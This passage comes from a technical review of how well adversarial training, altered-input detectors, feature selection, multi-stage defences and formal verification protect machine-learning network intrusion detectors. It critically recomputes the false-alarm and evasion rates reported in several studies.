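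The researchers combined three defences. One was a vote in which a flow passed only if all three networks classified it as harmless. This helped considerably. One attack method, for example, evaded the convolutional network 20% of the time but evaded the vote only 8% of the time. The vote doesn't protect against false-alarm attacks, though, because an attacker can trigger an alarm by fooling just one network.

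The second defence was ensemble adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had full access to the three networks and used three gradient-based methods to alter 250,000 malicious flows. They added the resulting altered flows, about 3.5 million in total, to the training data. They then reran the five original attacks on the retrained networks, so the attacker could adapt to them.

After retraining, the average evasion rate across the methods, the three networks and the vote fell from about 23% to 17% when the models only separated harmless from malicious traffic, and from 20% to 13% when they also had to name the type of attack. The paper's text gives the rates after retraining as 5.8% and 6.7%, but its charts show that these are the reductions in percentage points. One method's evasion rate against the C-LSTM rose from 6% to 19%.

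Zhang and colleagues also report how the retrained models performed on unaltered traffic. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall and from the dataset's share of malicious flows (16.3%).

| Model | Harmless flows flagged, before | After | Attacks missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
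| Convolutional network | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| C-LSTM | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Vote of all three | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

The fully connected network barely changed, but the others raised more false alarms and missed slightly fewer attacks, which is the trade-off to expect from training only on altered attacks. On the example network, retraining the voting system would add about 4,300 false alerts a day, nearly half as many as the attacker's flood, and catch one more unaltered attack every five days. Retraining would help mainly against altered attacks, and whether that justifies the extra alerts depends on how common such attacks are.

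The last defence was meant to detect an attacker's probing by storing recent flows from each address and blocking the address after about 200 very similar ones. It cut average evasion to between 0% and 7%, depending on the method. Most of the traffic that still evaded detection was infiltration traffic that the models mislabelled even when it was unaltered. Zhang and colleagues had removed a timing feature that identifies this traffic, and when they restored it, detection rose above 97%.

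These results support the paper's claim that the combined defences restored detection to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic. But adversarial training accounts for only a modest part of the improvement, and the query detector does nothing against an attacker who works out the changes on a surrogate model without querying the target.

### Higher scores in recent studies

Alatawi reports a much larger improvement. Her retrained models classified each input as normal, attack or altered attack. Adversarial training cut the average evasion rate from 56% to 25%. An ensemble of LightGBM models trained the same way cut it to 3%.

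Ensembles trained without altered examples did no better than the average single model, with evasion rates between 52% and 60%. Different voting rules may explain why this seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Alatawi's ensembles used majority votes, averaged probabilities or a further model that combined the predictions. In Zhang's older study, the ensemble raised an alarm if even one network flagged the traffic. Part of its robustness may therefore have come from flagging more traffic.

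The 3% figure is for attack methods that the defender had already seen. Alatawi used the same eight methods to make the training and test examples, and she computed the test examples on the original surrogate, not on the defended models. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which method had altered a flow, so the methods leave recognisable patterns in the features. The ensemble may have learned those patterns, which would help little against a method it had not been trained on.

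Her results also don't include a false-alarm rate for the defended models. The ensemble's balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of correct labels in each class averaged over the three classes, was 98%. It could have reached that average by labelling every ordinary and altered attack correctly while raising false alarms on 6% of benign traffic.

Soltani and colleagues also trained their detector on altered attacks, some made with the fast gradient sign method and others with a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce malicious examples that another fails to detect. In the detector's first layer, a group of classifiers examines each flow, and in the second, an autoencoder rechecks the flows they let through. Adversarial training raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0% on the NSL-KDD dataset and from 86.2% to 99.97% on UNSW-NB15.

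However, accuracy on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic was only 77.7%. If this figure and the 99.97% describe the same version of the system, nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. About 45% of the flows in the dataset's standard test set are harmless, so the system would have flagged roughly half of the harmless flows. That would be about 500,000 false alerts a day on the example network, even with no attacker.

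It isn't clear how much of this came from adversarial training, because the paper gives no accuracy for the system without it. The second layer also adds false alarms, since it can change a verdict from harmless to malicious but not the other way round. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the errors on a validation set, so if that set contained only harmless traffic, the layer would flag about 5% of harmless flows.

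### How much realism does the training need?

Of the four experiments, only Ahsan and Liu's used altered traffic that had crossed a network. The others changed feature values, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples weren't necessarily valid flows.

Liu and colleagues argue that training in feature space won't stop an attacker who changes real traffic, because adding a few packets can move a flow further than the training allowed for. They suggest training on altered packets instead, which takes more work.

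Training on unrealistic examples can still help. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares training on realistic and unrealistic examples in text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It reports that unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training on possibly invalid flows gave some protection against more tightly constrained attacks, although those attacks were also in feature space.

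*A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes training on random changes to features that an attacker can influence, within the rules of the network protocol. This avoids many impossible flows, but a random change is rarely the most damaging one. The model therefore trains mostly on typical changes rather than the worst ones, which the min-max objective targets.

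### Has anyone tested both sides?

The table compares the four experiments.

| Study | Traffic altered for training | Changes to real traffic? | Did the attacker adapt to the retrained model? | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Malicious | No | Yes, by running the attacks again | Evasion, plus both errors on ordinary traffic |
| Ahsan and Liu | Harmless | Yes | No, but one test used new topics and servers | False alarms on altered messages, plus both errors on ordinary traffic, rounded |
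| Alatawi | Malicious | No | No | Evasion, with no separate false-alarm rate |
| Soltani and colleagues | Malicious | No | No | Detection, with no separate false-alarm rate |

None of these studies trained a classifier on both altered harmless traffic and altered attacks, then tried to make it raise false alarms and miss attacks. The evidence therefore supports adversarial training against particular alterations, but not against an attacker who can choose which of the two errors to cause.

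Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a defence catches attacks. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, criticise adversarial training for depending on known attack patterns and for the resources retraining takes. They propose slightly altering the features an attacker seems to be probing, to confuse the attacker. Against one kind of attack, this defence raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of attacks the classifier caught fell from 18% to 3%. About 89.1% of the test flows were harmless, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been just as accurate.

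Combining the two kinds of training could work well where altered harmless traffic and altered attacks stay far apart, as with padded sensor messages and port scans, which differ in many features. It would be harder where they overlap, as in the two-feature example, and the defender would then have to choose between more false alarms and more missed attacks. The result would also depend on the ratio of altered attacks to altered harmless flows in the training data. At a thousand to one, the training would be nearly as one-sided as before.

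Adversarial training is also harder to maintain on an adaptive classifier, because the weights change with every update. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, alterations computed on one day's model had lost most of their effect a day later. Training examples made in the same way could go out of date just as quickly, so the defender might have to make new ones for each update and repeat the tests. Padded messages should stay useful for longer, because they are not computed from a particular set of weights.

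A SOC can also give an adaptive classifier one-sided adversarial training by accident, if it retrains the classifier on alerts it dismissed during a flood. Ahsan and Liu's smallest batch added about 3,300 altered messages to the training data, enough for the classifiers to accept the rest. The flood in the example network would supply that many in about nine hours.

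## What other defences have been tried, and do they add false alarms of their own?

Adversarial training has had mixed results, and researchers have tried several other defences. A defender can add a second detector that looks for altered inputs, choose features that an attacker can't easily control, combine several models and choose a response based on the suspected attack, or prove that a label won't change if the input changes only within a stated range. Any defence that flags altered traffic is also a classifier and has its own false positives. Because nearly all traffic is unaltered, even a low false-positive rate can produce more alerts than the attack would have.

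### Detecting altered inputs

In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a detector that sits in front of an intrusion classifier and rejects flows that attackers seem to have altered. They start from two observations. An altered attack still has to work as an attack, so it should stay close to other attacks even if the classifier labels it harmless. Attackers also prefer small changes, so an altered flow should lie just across the decision boundary.

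The cluster check uses a learning method that spreads labels from known flows to their neighbours, which gives a new flow a pair of probabilities $p$ for "harmless" and "malicious". The classifier gives its own pair, $q$. The score measures how much the two disagree:

$$s = \lVert p \rVert + \lVert q \rVert - \lVert p+q \rVert$$

If both are certain that the flow is malicious, the score is 0. If they are certain of opposite labels, it is $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. The boundary check adds small random noise to the flow many times and measures how much the classifier's output varies. MANDA combines the two scores with a logistic regression.

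Wang and colleagues tested it on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset, using harmless traffic and denial-of-service attacks. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and altered both kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of altered flows that each check caught at a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that it flagged 5% of unaltered flows as altered.

| Attack method | Cluster check alone | Boundary check alone | Both (MANDA) |
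|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 94.0% | 17.3% | 92.9% |
| The same method in many small steps | 98.4% | 27.9% | 98.0% |
| Search for the smallest change that works | 98.4% | 71.0% | 95.9% |

The abstract gives MANDA's detection rate as 98.41%, but in the detailed results this figure belongs to the cluster check alone. At this false-positive rate, adding the boundary check made detection slightly worse against all three methods.

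The 5% false-alarm rate matters more than the difference between 98% and 93%. MANDA would wrongly flag 50,000 of 1,000,000 ordinary flows, compared with about 1,000 false alerts a day from the classifier in the example network. During the flood of 9,000 altered flows, a detector with the reported rates would catch about 8,860 of them but also flag about 49,550 ordinary flows, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. This problem was not visible in the test, which used equal numbers of altered and unaltered flows. Grouping alerts by source would also help less than it does in a flood, since the wrongly flagged flows could come from anywhere on the network.

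A SOC could reduce the burden by running the detector only on flows that the classifier has flagged. If the 5% rate held for those flows, and the SOC dismissed every alert that the detector attributed to altered traffic, the flood would shrink from 9,000 alerts to about 140. The SOC would also dismiss about 5 of the 99 real attacks, and it would no longer detect evasion, because altered attacks that the classifier did not flag would never reach the detector.

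Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how MANDA worked and moved altered flows further from the decision boundary. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. As the attacker made the classifier more confident in its mistakes, the boundary check's score fell from 0.93 to 0.90, but MANDA's rose from 0.95 to 0.98 because the disagreement became easier for the cluster check to detect. This attacker did not try to fool the cluster check, so the test covers only half of the defence.

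The cluster check could also have trouble with harmless traffic. Wang and colleagues assume that an altered flow must stay near its own class to keep its purpose, and they rule out flows that are far from every class. Ahsan and Liu's padded sensor messages were far from normal ones but still delivered their readings. How MANDA would treat such messages is unknown.

MANDA's false-positive rate was between 2.5% and 7.0% when it caught 95% of altered flows in the newer CIC-IDS2017 dataset, with a classifier that also identified the type of attack. This test covered only evasion attacks.

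### Mapping the weak spots in advance

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, search for a model's weak spots before anyone attacks it. For each known flow that the model labels correctly, their software examines every alteration up to a chosen size and records the ranges of feature values, called counterexample regions, in which the label becomes wrong. When a new flow arrives, their system, Iceman, checks how many of the flow's features fall within these regions, giving more weight to features that matter more to the model.

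Iceman then gives the flow one of four labels: likely attack, likely false alarm, likely evasion or likely harmless. These labels are more useful to a SOC than a bare warning that a flow was altered, because an analyst can treat a suspected false alarm and a suspected evasion differently.

The search is exhaustive, but the final check is an estimate because Iceman stores the ranges for each feature separately. A flow can therefore match ranges from several regions without lying inside any one of them.

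Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two datasets of network traffic and two of vehicle traffic, and compared it with two earlier defences. GROOT trains decision trees to resist alterations of a stated size, and OC-Score looks for unusual paths through the trees. The table gives false-positive rates for harmless traffic. The defended models were tested on a set in which half of the samples were altered.

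| Dataset | No defence, ordinary traffic | GROOT | OC-Score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 7% | 11% | 3% | 4% |
| HCRL Survival Analysis (car) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| CIC-IoV-2024 (car) | 0% | 89% | 26% | 0% |

Iceman detected at least 99% of attacks on every dataset. The false alarms behind GROOT's 89% figure clearly came from the defence, because the undefended model raised none in the same test. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani think GROOT expanded the regions it labelled as attacks to include harmless traffic, because many attacks lay close to the boundary. One-sided adversarial training can move the boundary in the same way.

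In the other three tests, the undefended models raised between 7,552 and 11,520 false alarms. Most of these probably came from altered harmless flows, because two of the models had raised almost none on ordinary traffic. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report that Iceman reduced all three totals to zero. But Iceman had false-positive rates of 4% and 2%, so the zeros probably leave out new false alarms that it introduced.

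The alterations were also tiny, between 0.01% and 0.5% of a feature's range, while a padded message could land far outside the mapped regions. The attacker knew the model's type and features but attacked the undefended model, not Iceman. An adaptive classifier would also need a new map after each update, and building one took between 33 minutes and 2 hours 35 minutes on the researchers' computer.

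### Features that are hard to control

Another approach is to stop the classifier from relying on values the sender can easily change. In the industrial study, that would mean dropping the checksum and perhaps message length, although length can also be useful for detection.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an unrestricted attacker who knew the model cut its accuracy on NSL-KDD from 90.6% to between 0% and 2.4%. When the attacker couldn't change categorical features such as the protocol, and could change the others by at most 5% of their range, accuracy fell only to between 43% and 64%. The 5% limit may account for much of the difference, and accuracy counts false alarms and missed attacks together.

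Removing features has a drawback, as Zhang and colleagues found with infiltration traffic. The best features to remove may also differ between evasion and false-alarm flooding. An intruder can't easily control how a victim's server replies, so the replies are useful against evasion. Someone trying to cause false alarms may control both ends of a harmless connection, and can then alter the replies as easily as anything else.

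### Why fewer accidental false alarms may not help

Feature selection can also target ordinary false alarms. Ahmad and Ahmed designed their July 2026 method, BARS, for this purpose. It scores feature $j$ by how far the average value for each type of attack lies from the average for harmless traffic:

$$S_j = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lvert \mu_{c,j} - \mu_{0,j} \rvert$$

Here $\mu_{0,j}$ is the average for harmless traffic, $\mu_{c,j}$ is the average for attack type $c$, and $C$ is the number of attack types. BARS selects the features with the highest scores and skips any that nearly duplicate one it has already chosen. The method it improves on measures distances from the average of all traffic, and that average shifts towards the attacks when they make up most of the training data.

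With 20 features on UNSW-NB15, where most training flows are attacks, BARS cut the false-positive rate from 38.0% to 32.2%. Detection also fell from 99.3% to 97.1%, so BARS missed about four times as many attacks. Adjusting the threshold of a model without feature selection lowered the false-positive rate further, to 21.8%, with 95.7% detection. On CIC-IDS2017, where most traffic is harmless, as on a real network, BARS had a slightly higher false-positive rate than the older method (2.6% against 2.4%).

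None of the comparisons Ahmad and Ahmed tested was statistically significant. Each had only five pairs of results, and with so few pairs the usual two-sided version of their test cannot reach the 5% level, however consistent the results are.

Even a large improvement wouldn't necessarily protect against a deliberate flood. Ahmad and Ahmed assume an attacker who uses known attacks and doesn't adapt. For a harmless flow $x$ picked at random from ordinary traffic, and the set $P(x)$ of versions that an attacker could make from it, the two false-alarm rates are

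$$\text{accidental} = \Pr\left[f(x) = \text{malicious}\right]$$

$$\text{deliberate} = \Pr\left[f(x') = \text{malicious for some } x' \in P(x)\right]$$

A low rate of accidental false alarms on ordinary traffic doesn't show how many an attacker could cause deliberately by altering that traffic. Suppose a sensor's messages are between 20 and 60 bytes long, and a classifier flags the 2% that exceed 55 bytes. Raising the limit to 80 bytes removes every accidental false alarm, but an attacker who can pad the messages to 200 bytes can still make every one of them trigger a false alarm.

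BARS could even make this easier. It favours features on which attacks differ most from harmless traffic, regardless of who controls those features, so it may choose the ones an attacker would most want to change.

### Choosing a response to the suspected attack

Different alterations leave different traces, so some systems first infer how an attacker altered a flow and then adjust their response. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combines six classifiers and computes three warning signs for each flow: how uncertain the models are, how much they disagree, and how far the flow lies from harmless traffic. A large distance suggests that the attacker shifted many features or added noise to them, while a small one suggests changes computed from a model's gradient. AMDS then changes the weight of each sign and each classifier.

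On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, AMDS raised average accuracy on altered traffic from 80.9% to 84.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from one attack that added random noise, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. On the five gradient-based attacks, AMDS was slightly less accurate than its six classifiers voting without it.

Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell from 98.3% to 96.3%. The errors appear to be false alarms, because the published F1 scores match what a test set of only harmless flows would produce. In such a test, 96.3% accuracy gives an F1 score of 98.1% for "harmless" and 0% for any attack label the system wrongly uses. The average over three labels is 32.7%, the score that Olukola and Rahimi report. If so, the false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 3.7%, adding 20,000 false alarms per million harmless flows.

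AMDS also has a separate output that warns of altered traffic, with a threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered flows. In the test that measured its detection rate, it flagged only 1.8% to 14% of altered flows. Olukola and Rahimi don't reconcile this with the average area under the ROC curve of 0.94 that they report elsewhere. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that AMDS lets flows skip the check if its classifiers agree confidently, and a successful alteration might make them agree.

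They also tested two attacks designed with full knowledge of AMDS. The stronger one succeeded 4.2% of the time and left accuracy at 94.4%. The undefended classifiers scored 95.8% against the same attack, so the attack was weak and the result is little evidence of how well the defence works.

Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) built *SAGE*, which selects a defence for each sample from ten existing ones, including several forms of adversarial training. They ran altered samples through all ten, recorded which worked best on each, and trained a model to predict the best choice for new samples. They tested SAGE on four datasets with nine attack methods, mostly at attack strengths not used in training.

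The abstract reports an average improvement of 201% in F1 score over the best single defence. That figure comes from one dataset and depends heavily on one attack, for which the score rose from 2% to 40%. That dataset's average score rose only from 59.5% to 61.4%. The gains on the other three datasets were between 3 and 9 percentage points.

SAGE depends on having seen similar attacks in training. When Chen and colleagues left one attack method out of the training data, the F1 score against that method on one dataset fell from 71% to 31%. On unaltered traffic, SAGE scored higher than the undefended model on three datasets and slightly lower on the fourth. F1 combines false alarms and missed attacks, so these results don't give a false-positive rate. None of the attackers tried to mislead the model that chooses the defence.

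Ennaji and colleagues add noise to confuse a probing attacker. In the earlier example, this raised accuracy but let more attacks through, and a second test shows why. Altered inputs prepared on a surrogate model made the classifier flag about 83% of harmless flows. The defence cut this to about 36% (calculated from the published accuracy and recall), but detection of attacks also fell, from 95% to 42%. The noise had made the classifier more likely to label flows harmless, much as a higher threshold would. Ennaji and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the noise.

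### Proving that a label can't change

Formal verification proves that a classifier gives the same label to every point in a stated range, whereas testing can only show that particular attacks fail. The two-feature classifier from earlier has the score $0.8a + 0.6b - 1$, so an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can change the score by at most $1.4\epsilon$. The harmless flow starts at −0.3, so no such change can cause a false alarm while $\epsilon$ is below about 0.21. The malicious flow starts at 0.4, so it can't evade detection while $\epsilon$ is below about 0.29.

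Neural networks are harder to verify because their scores follow different formulas in different parts of the input space. Some verification programs check all the parts exactly, which becomes too slow for large networks. Others use a looser estimate, which is faster but sometimes inconclusive.

Most guarantees cover a small range around one known flow, but Flood writes rules for whole regions of traffic. The port-scan rule requires the classifier to label a flow malicious if it closely follows another between the same two machines and its first few packets have sizes typical of a scan. Other rules describe traffic that the classifier must label harmless. During training, Flood searches for flows that break the rules and adds them to the training data, then uses a verifier to check the finished model.

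He trained models on attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the 2018 dataset and on traffic he generated under varied network conditions. Accuracy on datasets not used for training improved by more than 35%. The verified models were small, and he found a leading model too complex to verify against his rules.

A proof covers an attacker who knows the whole system, provided the attacker stays within the stated range, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If a rule labels every flow in a region malicious, a harmless flow built to fit that region is certain to raise a false alarm. Patton and colleagues exploited the same weakness in signatures in 2001. If a rule guarantees the label "harmless", an attack that fits the rule is certain to pass.

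Verification doesn't change a model's predictions, so it adds no false alarms by itself. Training a model to pass verification may add some, as GROOT's results suggest. Each update to an adaptive classifier invalidates the earlier proof, so the operator has to verify the model again.

### Costs compared

| Defence | Error it can reduce | Error it may increase | Tested on altered harmless traffic? |
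|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors of altered inputs (MANDA, Iceman) | Both | False alarms if the SOC investigates every flag, missed attacks if it dismisses flagged alerts | Yes, by changing feature values. MANDA's test covered it on one of two datasets, and Iceman's apparently on three of four |
| Features that are hard to control | Both | Both, because the classifier has less information | Yes, in Wang and colleagues' test, but without separate error rates |
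| Multi-stage systems (AMDS, SAGE, Ennaji and colleagues) | Both, depending on the system | False alarms in AMDS, missed attacks in Ennaji and colleagues' system | Apparently in Ennaji and colleagues' test. AMDS and SAGE have no separate results |
| Formal guarantees | Whichever error the proof covers | False alarms or missed attacks, if the operator retrains the model to make the proof possible | Flood's rules include harmless regions, but Zaro's proofs cover only evasion |
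| BARS, for contrast | Accidental false alarms | Missed attacks | No |

Running several of these defences together could increase false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary flows, and their mistakes are independent, alerting whenever either one flags a flow would produce 97,500 false alerts per million ordinary flows. Requiring both to agree would cut this to 2,500, but an attacker would then need to fool only one of them.

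The two detectors' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent either. A large monthly file transfer is very different from known traffic by almost any measure, so both might flag it. Adding recent examples of such traffic to their training data would help, but the operator would then have to protect that data from poisoning too.
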